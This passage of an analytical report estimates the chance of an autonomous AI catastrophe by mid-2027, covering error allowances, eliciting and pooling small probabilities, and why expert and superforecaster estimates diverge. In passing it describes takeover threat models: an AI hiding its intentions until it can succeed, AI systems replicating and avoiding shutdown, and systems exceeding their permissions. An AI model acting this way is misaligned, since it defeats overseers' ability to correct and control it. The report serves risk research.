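Smaller disasters would probably come first, too. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether an estimate of a rare disaster fits the record of smaller ones. If the chance of 100 million deaths from autonomous AI in six months were 0.5%, and death tolls followed the shallower of the two illustrative power laws, with $\alpha = 0.5$, we should expect about five events every six months that kill at least 100 people. There is no record of any. This is good evidence against a high risk of accidents that vary smoothly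 in size, but weaker evidence against a takeover, because a capable system might avoid doing anything alarming until it could succeed.

The short window also leaves little time for a catastrophe by an unknown route. Covid-19 took about nine months to kill its first million people by official counts, even though little stopped it from spreading across the world. An unforeseen danger would have to appear and then kill 100 times as many people in less time. This is a strong reason for a small allowance if only deaths inside the window count, but not if permanent loss of control counts as the catastrophe.

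Finally, an estimator who sets the allowance without a method can justify any number. One test is to apply the same allowance to other dangers. The running estimate's flaw term is 0.025% for six months. Adding that to each of 40 supposedly remote dangers would make the total chance of an event killing 100 million people about 1% every six months, or 87% over a century. The past hundred years had no such event. That could be luck, but anyone who uses this allowance for AI should be able to explain why it fits AI better than the other 39 dangers.

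### Reasons for a large allowance

As with other errors in an estimate close to zero, overlooked safeguards and overlooked dangers do not cancel out. Suppose there is an even chance that unknown factors make the risk ten times lower or ten times higher than 0.009%. The average is then

$$\frac{0.0009\% + 0.09\%}{2} \approx 0.045\%$$

which is five times the original estimate. The existence of unknown safeguards is a reason to make the allowance smaller, but they would have to be much more common or more effective than unknown dangers to remove it.

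AI also changes faster than the fields the error rates come from. Siu and colleagues object to treating reactors in different countries and decades as interchangeable, and that objection applies more strongly to treating an AI forecast like a reactor assessment or a biomedical paper. Reactor designs stay in use for decades, which gives engineers time to learn from accidents. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a safety argument may be out of date before anyone finds its mistakes. An error rate from a slower field therefore seems more likely to be too low for AI than too high.

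The argument from speed is a better reason for a high error rate than for a high fallback probability. It makes an estimator more likely to be wrong about AI, but it is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely when the estimator is wrong. In the Anthropic incidents, for example, the assumption that the tests were offline was false, but the consequences were still limited.

### Choosing and reporting the allowance

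An estimator should choose a historical record before seeing how it affects the answer, and explain how it resembles the argument. The upper end of the retraction estimate is an error rate of 1%, which suits a carefully checked argument. The low end of the experiments on overconfidence is 20%, which suits an argument closer to an expert's guess, although those experiments tested ranges for quantities rather than whole arguments. The running estimate uses 5%, a judgment that falls between the two.

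The calculation also needs the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which none of these records gives. The table uses three values: 0.055%, from spreading AIRO's forecast for 2030 evenly; 0.5%, from the running estimate; and 2%, for someone who thinks about four in ten flaws are of the worst kind, where the true risk is 4.5%. Each result combines one of these values with the uncorrected estimate of 0.009%.

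| Chance that the argument is flawed | Fallback 0.055% | Fallback 0.5% | Fallback 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.014% | 0.029% |
| 5% | 0.011% | 0.034% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 0.018% | 0.11% | 0.41% |

The illustrative estimate stays at 0.034%, but defensible inputs give results from about 0.009% to 0.4%. Raising the error rate from 1% to 20% only doubles the result with the lowest fallback, but multiplies it by 14 with the highest. Better data on error rates would therefore matter most to people who think a flaw could conceal a serious danger.

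The reactor record can serve as a rough check. Multiplying 0.009% by six, the gap for American reactors, gives 0.054%. If the error rate is 5%, that corresponds to a fallback of about 0.9%, not far from the running estimate's 0.5%. Multiplying by 700, the smallest of Raju's gaps, gives about 6%, which is more than a 5% error rate could produce even if every flaw in the argument made catastrophe certain.

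## Asking for, combining and checking very small probabilities

Several inputs to the running estimate, such as the 5% chance of an attempt and the 0.5% fallback, are judgments. An estimator can ask other people for their judgments, but people find very small probabilities hard to express, and the form of the question can greatly change their answers.

### How the question changes the answer

For comparison with its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 members of the public, all college graduates, how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. It recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

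The institute then asked the same group again in a different format. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower than before, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

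Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

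The experiment changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Showing the same examples as percentages, or using odds with only common events as examples, would help separate the two effects. In a later test, the institute removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or they may just have meant "very unlikely", in which case 1 in 15 million is not really an estimate.

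The estimate is also probably too low. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a one in 13,000 chance of extinction over 78 years. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, but it is hard to justify putting their risk 1,000 times lower, especially since they have nuclear weapons. The second format therefore did not simply correct the first.

By the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this experiment on experts or superforecasters. The effect should be smaller for them, because many experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But experts can also be subject to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median for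 extinction by 2100 began at 6% and ended at 3%. This is consistent with anchoring, though many of the experts would have known the earlier estimates anyway. Even a much weaker effect than the one on the public would matter. If the second format divided the experts' answer by only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%.

### Better ways to ask

An odds scale, with equal steps from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, at least lets people give very small answers. A slider that moves in whole percentage points has nothing between 0 and 1%, and 1% is 200 times the illustrative starting number of 0.005%. Suppose ten people all believe 0.005%, but nine choose 0 and one chooses 1%. Their mean answer is 0.1%, which is 20 times what any of them believes. However, the end points of an odds scale may themselves become anchors.

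Comparison with known risks can help people use such a scale. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of around one in 50,000. Her estimate rose, so examples don't always push answers down. This was one person answering one question, and Karger did not yet know whether examples improve accuracy on average.

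The examples also have to be the same kind of risk as the one being estimated. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give the annual risk of death in the United States as one in 3.5 million from terrorism, one in 8 million from floods and one in 9 million from earthquakes. These are risks to one person, while the running estimate is the chance of an event that would kill about one person in 80. If the chance of that event is 0.034%, an average person's chance of dying in it is about one in 240,000, which is around 30 times an American's risk from terrorism over the same six months. Comparing 0.034% directly with the terrorism risk would make that ratio 80 times too large.

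World events are better comparisons. Spreading Samotsvety's ten-year forecasts evenly gives a six-month chance of killing a million people of about 0.05% for a volcanic eruption and about 0.001% for an asteroid impact. An estimator can ask whether an autonomous AI catastrophe by June 2027 is more or less likely than each of these. Under the running estimate, the catastrophe is a little less likely than the eruption and much more likely than the impact. Someone who finds that ranking absurd has a reason to revise the estimate, though the comparison figures are also forecasts.

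A third remedy is to split the question into steps, as the running estimate does. People then judge probabilities of 9%, 5% and 2% rather than their product, 0.009%. But errors multiply too, so if reluctance to give small numbers doubles each of the three estimates, the product is eight times too high. The answer can also depend on how the steps are divided. Someone who gives a 2% chance of success might, when asked separately, give a 30% chance that the system evades detection and a 20% chance that it then kills 100 million people in time, which multiply to 6%. Asking for both the whole and the parts reveals the inconsistency, and the person can then consider which answer they trust.

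### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

People may also answer carelessly if no one will ever score them. *Reciprocal scoring* is meant to fix this by rewarding forecasters for predicting what a skilled group will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends dividing good forecasters into two independent teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

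The hope is that forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and get near the truth will do best by working hard too. But forecasters can also win by settling on a less careful answer. Suppose three forecasters share a prize if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all research the question and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all answer zero. Each of these outcomes is stable, because no forecaster can gain by being the only one to change their answer. If they know that one of them always does the research, and expect research to lead everybody to the same number, only the researched answer is stable.

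Reciprocal scoring performed well on ordinary questions. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as temperatures, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third knew that nobody would score them. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring for accuracy, and better than no scoring. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible.

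This is encouraging, but none of the questions required a very small probability, and everyone could find useful evidence in the news or in past data. The paper's own model helps explain why the method might fail without such evidence. If a forecaster gives weight $\alpha$ to being right and weight $\pi$ to the prize, the best answer to report is

$$f = \frac{\alpha t + \pi g}{\alpha + \pi}$$

where $t$ is the forecaster's own estimate and $g$ is what they expect the group to say. When everyone has independent, unbiased information, $t$ and $g$ are the same and honesty pays. But suppose a forecaster believes 3%, expects the group to say 0.01%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth. The best answer is then 0.31%, and the group loses most of what this person knows or believes.

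Published results make this worse, as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Once a tournament's medians are public, the easiest way to predict the next group's forecasts is to adjust those medians slightly. Forecasts could then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

Skill at predicting other people's forecasts is ambiguous evidence that a forecaster is right about AI. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This skill is associated with accuracy on short-range questions, which gives the low estimates some support. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*,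 found that people strongly concerned about AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so they would score badly on this skill whether or not they were right about AI.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose four forecasters give 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 3% for the same event. The mean is 0.78%, the median is 0.055%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 0.075%. The choice of rule can change the answer by a factor of about 14. The next table also shows what happens when one forecaster gives a more extreme answer.

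| Pooling rule | Original forecasts | 3% becomes 30% | One 0.01% becomes 1 in 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.78% | 7.5% | 0.78% |
| Median | 0.055% | 0.055% | 0.055% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.075% | 0.14% | 0.012% |

The mean is the right answer if exactly one of the four forecasts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. Its weakness is that a single forecast, made carelessly or to get attention, can outweigh all the others. Here the 3% forecast accounts for 96% of the mean.

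The median prevents this, which is why Karger and colleagues' paper on reciprocal scoring uses it in its experiments. AIRO uses it too. But the median stays the same however high the most worried forecaster's estimate is, even if that person has found something the others missed. With an even number of forecasters, it also depends on the scale used to average the middle two estimates. The midpoint of 0.01% and 0.1% is 0.055% on a linear scale but about 0.03% on a logarithmic scale.

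The geometric mean of odds, which Samotsvety used, treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equally large errors. This makes sense if the forecasters have similar evidence and are roughly as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it. But a single tiny answer can pull the result down far, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes it zero. Estimators then have to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, which is one more arbitrary choice.

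For AI catastrophe, the mean seems better justified, because the forecasters disagree about how the world works, not just about a measurement. But their forecasts need not get equal weight. If an estimator thinks the 3% forecaster has a one in 20 chance of being right, instead of one in four, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three, the weighted mean is 0.19%. The estimator can defend or revise that one in 20, whereas the median and the geometric mean leave the judgment implicit in a formula. Publishing the four original forecasts lets readers apply their own weights.

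### Why track records hardly help

Ideally, the weights would come from forecasters' past accuracy. But telling good forecasts of rare events from bad ones takes a very large number of questions. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% for every question in a set and another gives 0.01%. If $k$ of the $n$ events happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a ratio of

$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.0001}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9999}\right)^{n-k}$$

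Each event that happens multiplies the ratio by ten, and each one that doesn't lowers it by 0.09%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the logarithm of the ratio grows by about 0.0014 per question on average. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 then takes

$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.0014} \approx 2{,}100$$

independent questions. Even that is only an average. There is a 12% chance that none of the 2,100 events happens, in which case the record favours the wrong forecaster by almost seven to one.

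Six-month forecasts of AI catastrophe can be checked against only one outcome every half-year. Suppose one person gives a probability of 3% for the next six months and another gives 0.01%. If no catastrophe occurs, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of only $0.9999/0.97$, or about 1.03. Someone who initially trusted them equally would now favour the second by 50.8% to 49.2%. If both kept repeating their forecasts, it would take nearly fifty years without a catastrophe for the odds to reach 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the first person by 300 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

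Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point with two imaginary forecasters. One knows the true probability of each event. The other does too, but never forecasts below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about 100 million questions under the *logarithmic score*, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It would take about a trillion under the *Brier score*, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not).

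These numbers are so large mostly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores on ordinary events would be identical, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%. A test could therefore detect exaggeration of rare risks in principle, and one that used only rare events would need thousands of questions. But those questions would also have to resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the skill to carry over.

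### Whether AI forecasters can do better

AI models have matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, but neither has been shown to forecast rare events well. If an event has a true probability of 0.01%, a forecaster who says 1% loses an average of only about 0.0001 points on the Brier score. A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% loses 0.01 points, or 100 times as much. Two forecasters can therefore have almost the same overall score even if one exaggerates rare risks a hundredfold.

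AI models have the advantage that they can make large numbers of forecasts without getting tired, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes in introducing AIRO. A panel of people would struggle to answer 2,100 careful questions about rare events, but a model could do so every week. For example, it could forecast whether each of several thousand towns will have a destructive earthquake or a large chemical leak within the month. The results would show whether events the model gives a one in 1,000 chance happen about once in 1,000 cases. They would provide less evidence about its forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the model can look up how often towns have had earthquakes, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophe.

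An estimator could also easily repeat the experiment done with the public on a model, by asking fresh copies the same question as a percentage and as odds, with different examples each time. If the format changed the answer by a factor of ten, the answer would be uncertain by at least that much. Consistent answers would be reassuring, but they could still all be wrong.

### Whether to use such numbers at all

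Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event closely resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparably well-tested theory covers technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers", and we can't use track records to decide whose judgment to trust.

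They have no objection to such forecasts as research or as help for private companies. Their concern is with governments that restrict people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models. Governments owe those people a justification, and a 1% estimate from a forecaster with a good record is a weak one.

The criticism applies to much of the running estimate, because only its capability input is based on measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor note that any allowance for errors in the model has to be a guess too. They also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. A weaker reason they give is that scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to report the higher end of their range. But someone evenly divided between 0.01% and 1% *should* report about 0.5%, because that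 is their overall probability.

Harford doubts that the numbers would be useful even if they were accurate. He thinks people often make predictions as small talk or to get attention, and that talk of AI doom distracts from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. He describes a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct probability of AI catastrophe would still not know which safeguard to build.

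Harford also observes that setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die. This matters less for the threshold of 100 million deaths, since almost 99% of humanity would survive a catastrophe of that size. The bigger obstacle to scoring these forecasts is that such catastrophes are rare.

The main reply to these critics is that decisions depend on a probability whether or not anyone states it. Karger made this point to Rodriguez, adding that an explicit number at least lets people see where they disagree. Suppose a precaution costs $K$ and would remove a fraction $r$ of the risk of a loss $L$. It is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above

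$$p^* = \frac{K}{rL}$$

If the precaution costs 10 billion dollars and would halve the risk of 100 million deaths, and the government values each life at a million dollars, the break-even probability $p^*$ is 0.02%. A government that accepts those values but rejects the precaution is acting as if the probability were lower than 0.02%. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

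This reply shows that governments can't avoid the question, but it doesn't make the answers reliable. In the example, the illustrative starting number of 0.005% is too low to justify the precaution and the running estimate of 0.034% is high enough, but neither is accurate enough to settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay replied that the policies should also make sense if the risk is high. That seems right, since if nobody can know how large the risk is, governments can't assume it is small. The same uncertainty is a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

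Another reader pointed out that a forecast may already include people's response to the danger. If astronomers were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. A low forecast for AI could similarly depend on safeguards that a government might drop after reading it.

Conditional questions can deal with this if the estimator chooses the condition carefully. Suppose the question asks for the probability of catastrophe "if governments halt large training runs". Governments might do so only after something alarming had happened, so the forecast could be higher with a halt than without one, even if halting reduces the risk. In their paper on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues solved the same problem for Covid-19 policies by asking forecasters to assume that a policy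 took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. The difference between that forecast and one without the policy is then an estimate of the policy's effect.

Nobody can observe both the world where a condition comes true and the world where it doesn't, but forecasts of whether it comes true can be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and epidemics, most participants were wrong about when AI would match a top team of virologists. Between 2022 and 2023, the institute also developed "conditional trees", an experimental method for finding questions that bear on the risk from advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones like these, as long as the milestones are clearly defined and matter outside a benchmark.

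Forecasters can also practise on smaller harms. One of AIRO's thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and Harford grants that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead could save very many lives in expectation.

In June 2027, someone could score the running estimate's 34% chance that the best systems reach a one-month time horizon, provided METR has long enough tasks to measure it. The estimate's 5% chance of an attempt is much harder to test. AIRO's forecasts of misalignment incidents come closest to testing it, but an estimator would still have to judge how much a system that exceeds its permissions reveals about one that could kill 100 million people.

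## Why forecasters' numbers differ so widely

People who have studied the same arguments about AI can still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than 100. The Forecasting Research Institute has measured this several times. In its 2022 tournament, the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts estimated how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. In May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe of the same size in the ninth round of its survey panel, LEAP, and it reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people who disagreed strongly and asked them about existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

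| Group (median forecast) | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | Same | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | Same | 1% | 5% | 10% |
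| *Roots* sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | – | – | 0.12% |
| *Roots* concerned group, 2023 | Same | – | – | 20% |

The institute's summary of the 2026 round highlights only the experts' medians for this event, so the XPT is still the best source for comparing experts with superforecasters. The two expert forecasts for 2030 are almost the same, but the later one covers about half as much time. If the risk is spread evenly over each forecast's period, the later forecast gives a probability of 0.033% per six months, compared with 0.021% for the XPT experts and 0.0006% for the XPT superforecasters.

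Some individuals give far higher numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to run the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, thought the risk of AI taking over within the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (interview in Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Ten per cent is about 150 times the LEAP experts' yearly rate, although a takeover might not kill 100 million people.

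### Eight weeks of argument

The *Roots* study had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, all of them experts in the field. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, made forecasts and argued with one another online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

Over the course of the debate, the sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This reduced the gap from a factor of 250 to about 170, but the debate may not have caused the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much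 of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100 and would in most cases be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, about 5%.

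The example below shows why one answer may have so little effect. Its inputs are invented, but they reproduce the two groups' final medians. A consistent person's forecast today is the average of the forecasts they would make with and without METR's finding, weighted by how likely they think the finding is.

| | Chance of the finding | Forecast with the finding | Forecast without it | Forecast today |
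|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 40% | 26% | 16% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

The finding would multiply this sceptic's estimate by eight. The ratio between the two people's estimates would fall from 170 to 26, but the difference would grow from 20 percentage points to 25. The study's 5% is in percentage points, and on that scale a sceptic's move from 0.1% to 1% hardly shows, so the figure may understate how much evidence could matter to someone estimating a very small probability.

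The two groups also expected different evidence to change their forecasts. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about whether alignment research would succeed, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from many of the usual measures of its capabilities.

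### Different events

The two kinds of forecaster disagree less when the event is less extreme. The next table compares their forecasts for five events. The last row comes from LEAP in 2026 and the others from the XPT, where extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Event caused by AI | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
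| More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |

The ratio of the experts' estimates to the superforecasters' is largest for the most extreme events and the earliest deadlines. For the mildest event, the superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than the experts. An autonomous catastrophe by June 2027 has a lower threshold than the death of 10% of humanity, which should narrow the gap between the two groups, but its much earlier deadline should widen it.

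The *Roots* participants came close to agreeing when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. So the sceptics did not think AI was safe, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They mostly expected the harm to come later and to stop short of extinction.

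Forecasters also disagree about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. LEAP participants who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. Someone who counts every future war as an AI catastrophe, because armies will use AI, will give a higher probability than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same number of deaths.

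Even one interview can produce several numbers. Christiano gave a takeover risk of around 10%, and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. The one-in-three figure is about capability and the 50% figure has no deadline, so neither estimates the risk of catastrophe in the next year.

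### How much speed explains

LEAP helps isolate the effect of speed because the same experts made forecasts for both slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of catastrophe by 2030 is about 12 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and for 2050 and 2100 it is five times as high. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt.

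These factors are upper limits on what an ordinary disagreement about speed can do, because few people are certain of either scenario. If someone gives rapid progress a probability $w$, and we ignore scenarios in between, their overall forecast is

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{slow}} + w\,P_{\text{rapid}}$$

The experts' overall forecasts of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 both imply that $w$ is about 25%. This is approximate, because medians need not combine this way, but it is close to the 23% the institute reported in 2025. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that participants had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, rather than the probability of each scenario.

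Suppose two people accept the experts' forecasts for each scenario, but one sets $w$ at 10% and the other at 50%. Their forecasts for 2030 would be 0.17% and 0.54%, a factor of three apart, and their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 would be a factor of two apart. The XPT groups differed by a factor of 35 for 2030 and about six for 2100, so disagreement about speed probably explains a substantial part of the gap, but less than half.

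The calculation could understate the effect of speed, because Christiano worries about systems much better than humans at almost everything, and those would be more capable than the systems in the rapid scenario. But speed alone can't explain the concerned group's estimate in *Roots*. Even in the rapid scenario, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of a far more severe event, without assuming rapid progress.

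The *Roots* groups also agreed that powerful AI was coming, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists, which is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The groups therefore disagree almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

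Timing also matters, because AI that arrives in 2090 has only ten years to cause a catastrophe before the 2100 deadline. The sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Their median year for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

### Who moved in 2026

Several forecasters changed their views in 2026 on how fast AI would advance. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly. The forecasts changed much more less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its forecasters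 all said that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, would probably arrive in 2027. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The same update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

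Their main reason was METR's report that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most of the resulting dates fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on METR's report or on information from Anthropic and its staff. The group got the February date by keeping only the runs of its existing model that matched METR's estimate. Those runs were unusual, and the model had just made a bad prediction. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. The group says it published quickly and may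 have made modelling errors, but thinks these are very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down by much.

Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade but now expects it by 2030, and cites METR's report. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. When several people respond to the same report, their updates do not independently confirm one another.

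Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together in late November with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who still expects a longer wait. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The two disagreed mainly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems keep improving AI research without needing more computers and might make ten years' worth of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this over the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

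METR's report does not settle this dispute. Anthropic's progress sped up while its supply of computing power was still growing, so the report does not show how much progress better software could bring if that supply were fixed. In any case, the two forecasts differ by a factor of only three to five, and both men thought even the lower one was high enough to require a serious plan.

### From capability to catastrophe

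An AI system that can replace researchers may not be able to kill 100 million people. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, such a system may not arrive before June.

Suppose the November updates convince an estimator to raise the running estimate's chance of a capable system by June from 9% to 50%. If the 5% chance of an attempt and 2% chance of success stay the same, the uncorrected estimate rises from 0.009% to 0.05%. After the correction for argument error, this large change of mind about capability only about doubles the final estimate, from 0.034% to about 0.073%.

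To reach Christiano's numbers, an estimator also has to change the later steps. Christiano thinks that if developers go ahead at full speed, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and significantly more than a 10% chance of a takeover. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the chance of a takeover given superintelligence must be above 30%. The matching figure in the running estimate is 0.1% (5% times 2%).

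Much of this 300-fold difference could come from different definitions of success. The 2% chance of success is for a system that has only weeks to kill 100 million people. A superintelligence would be far more capable, and a takeover would not have to kill anyone by June. Raising the chance of success to 50% for these reasons would raise the overall estimate from 0.1% to 2.5%. A greater chance that the system makes an attempt would then have to explain the remaining factor of 12.

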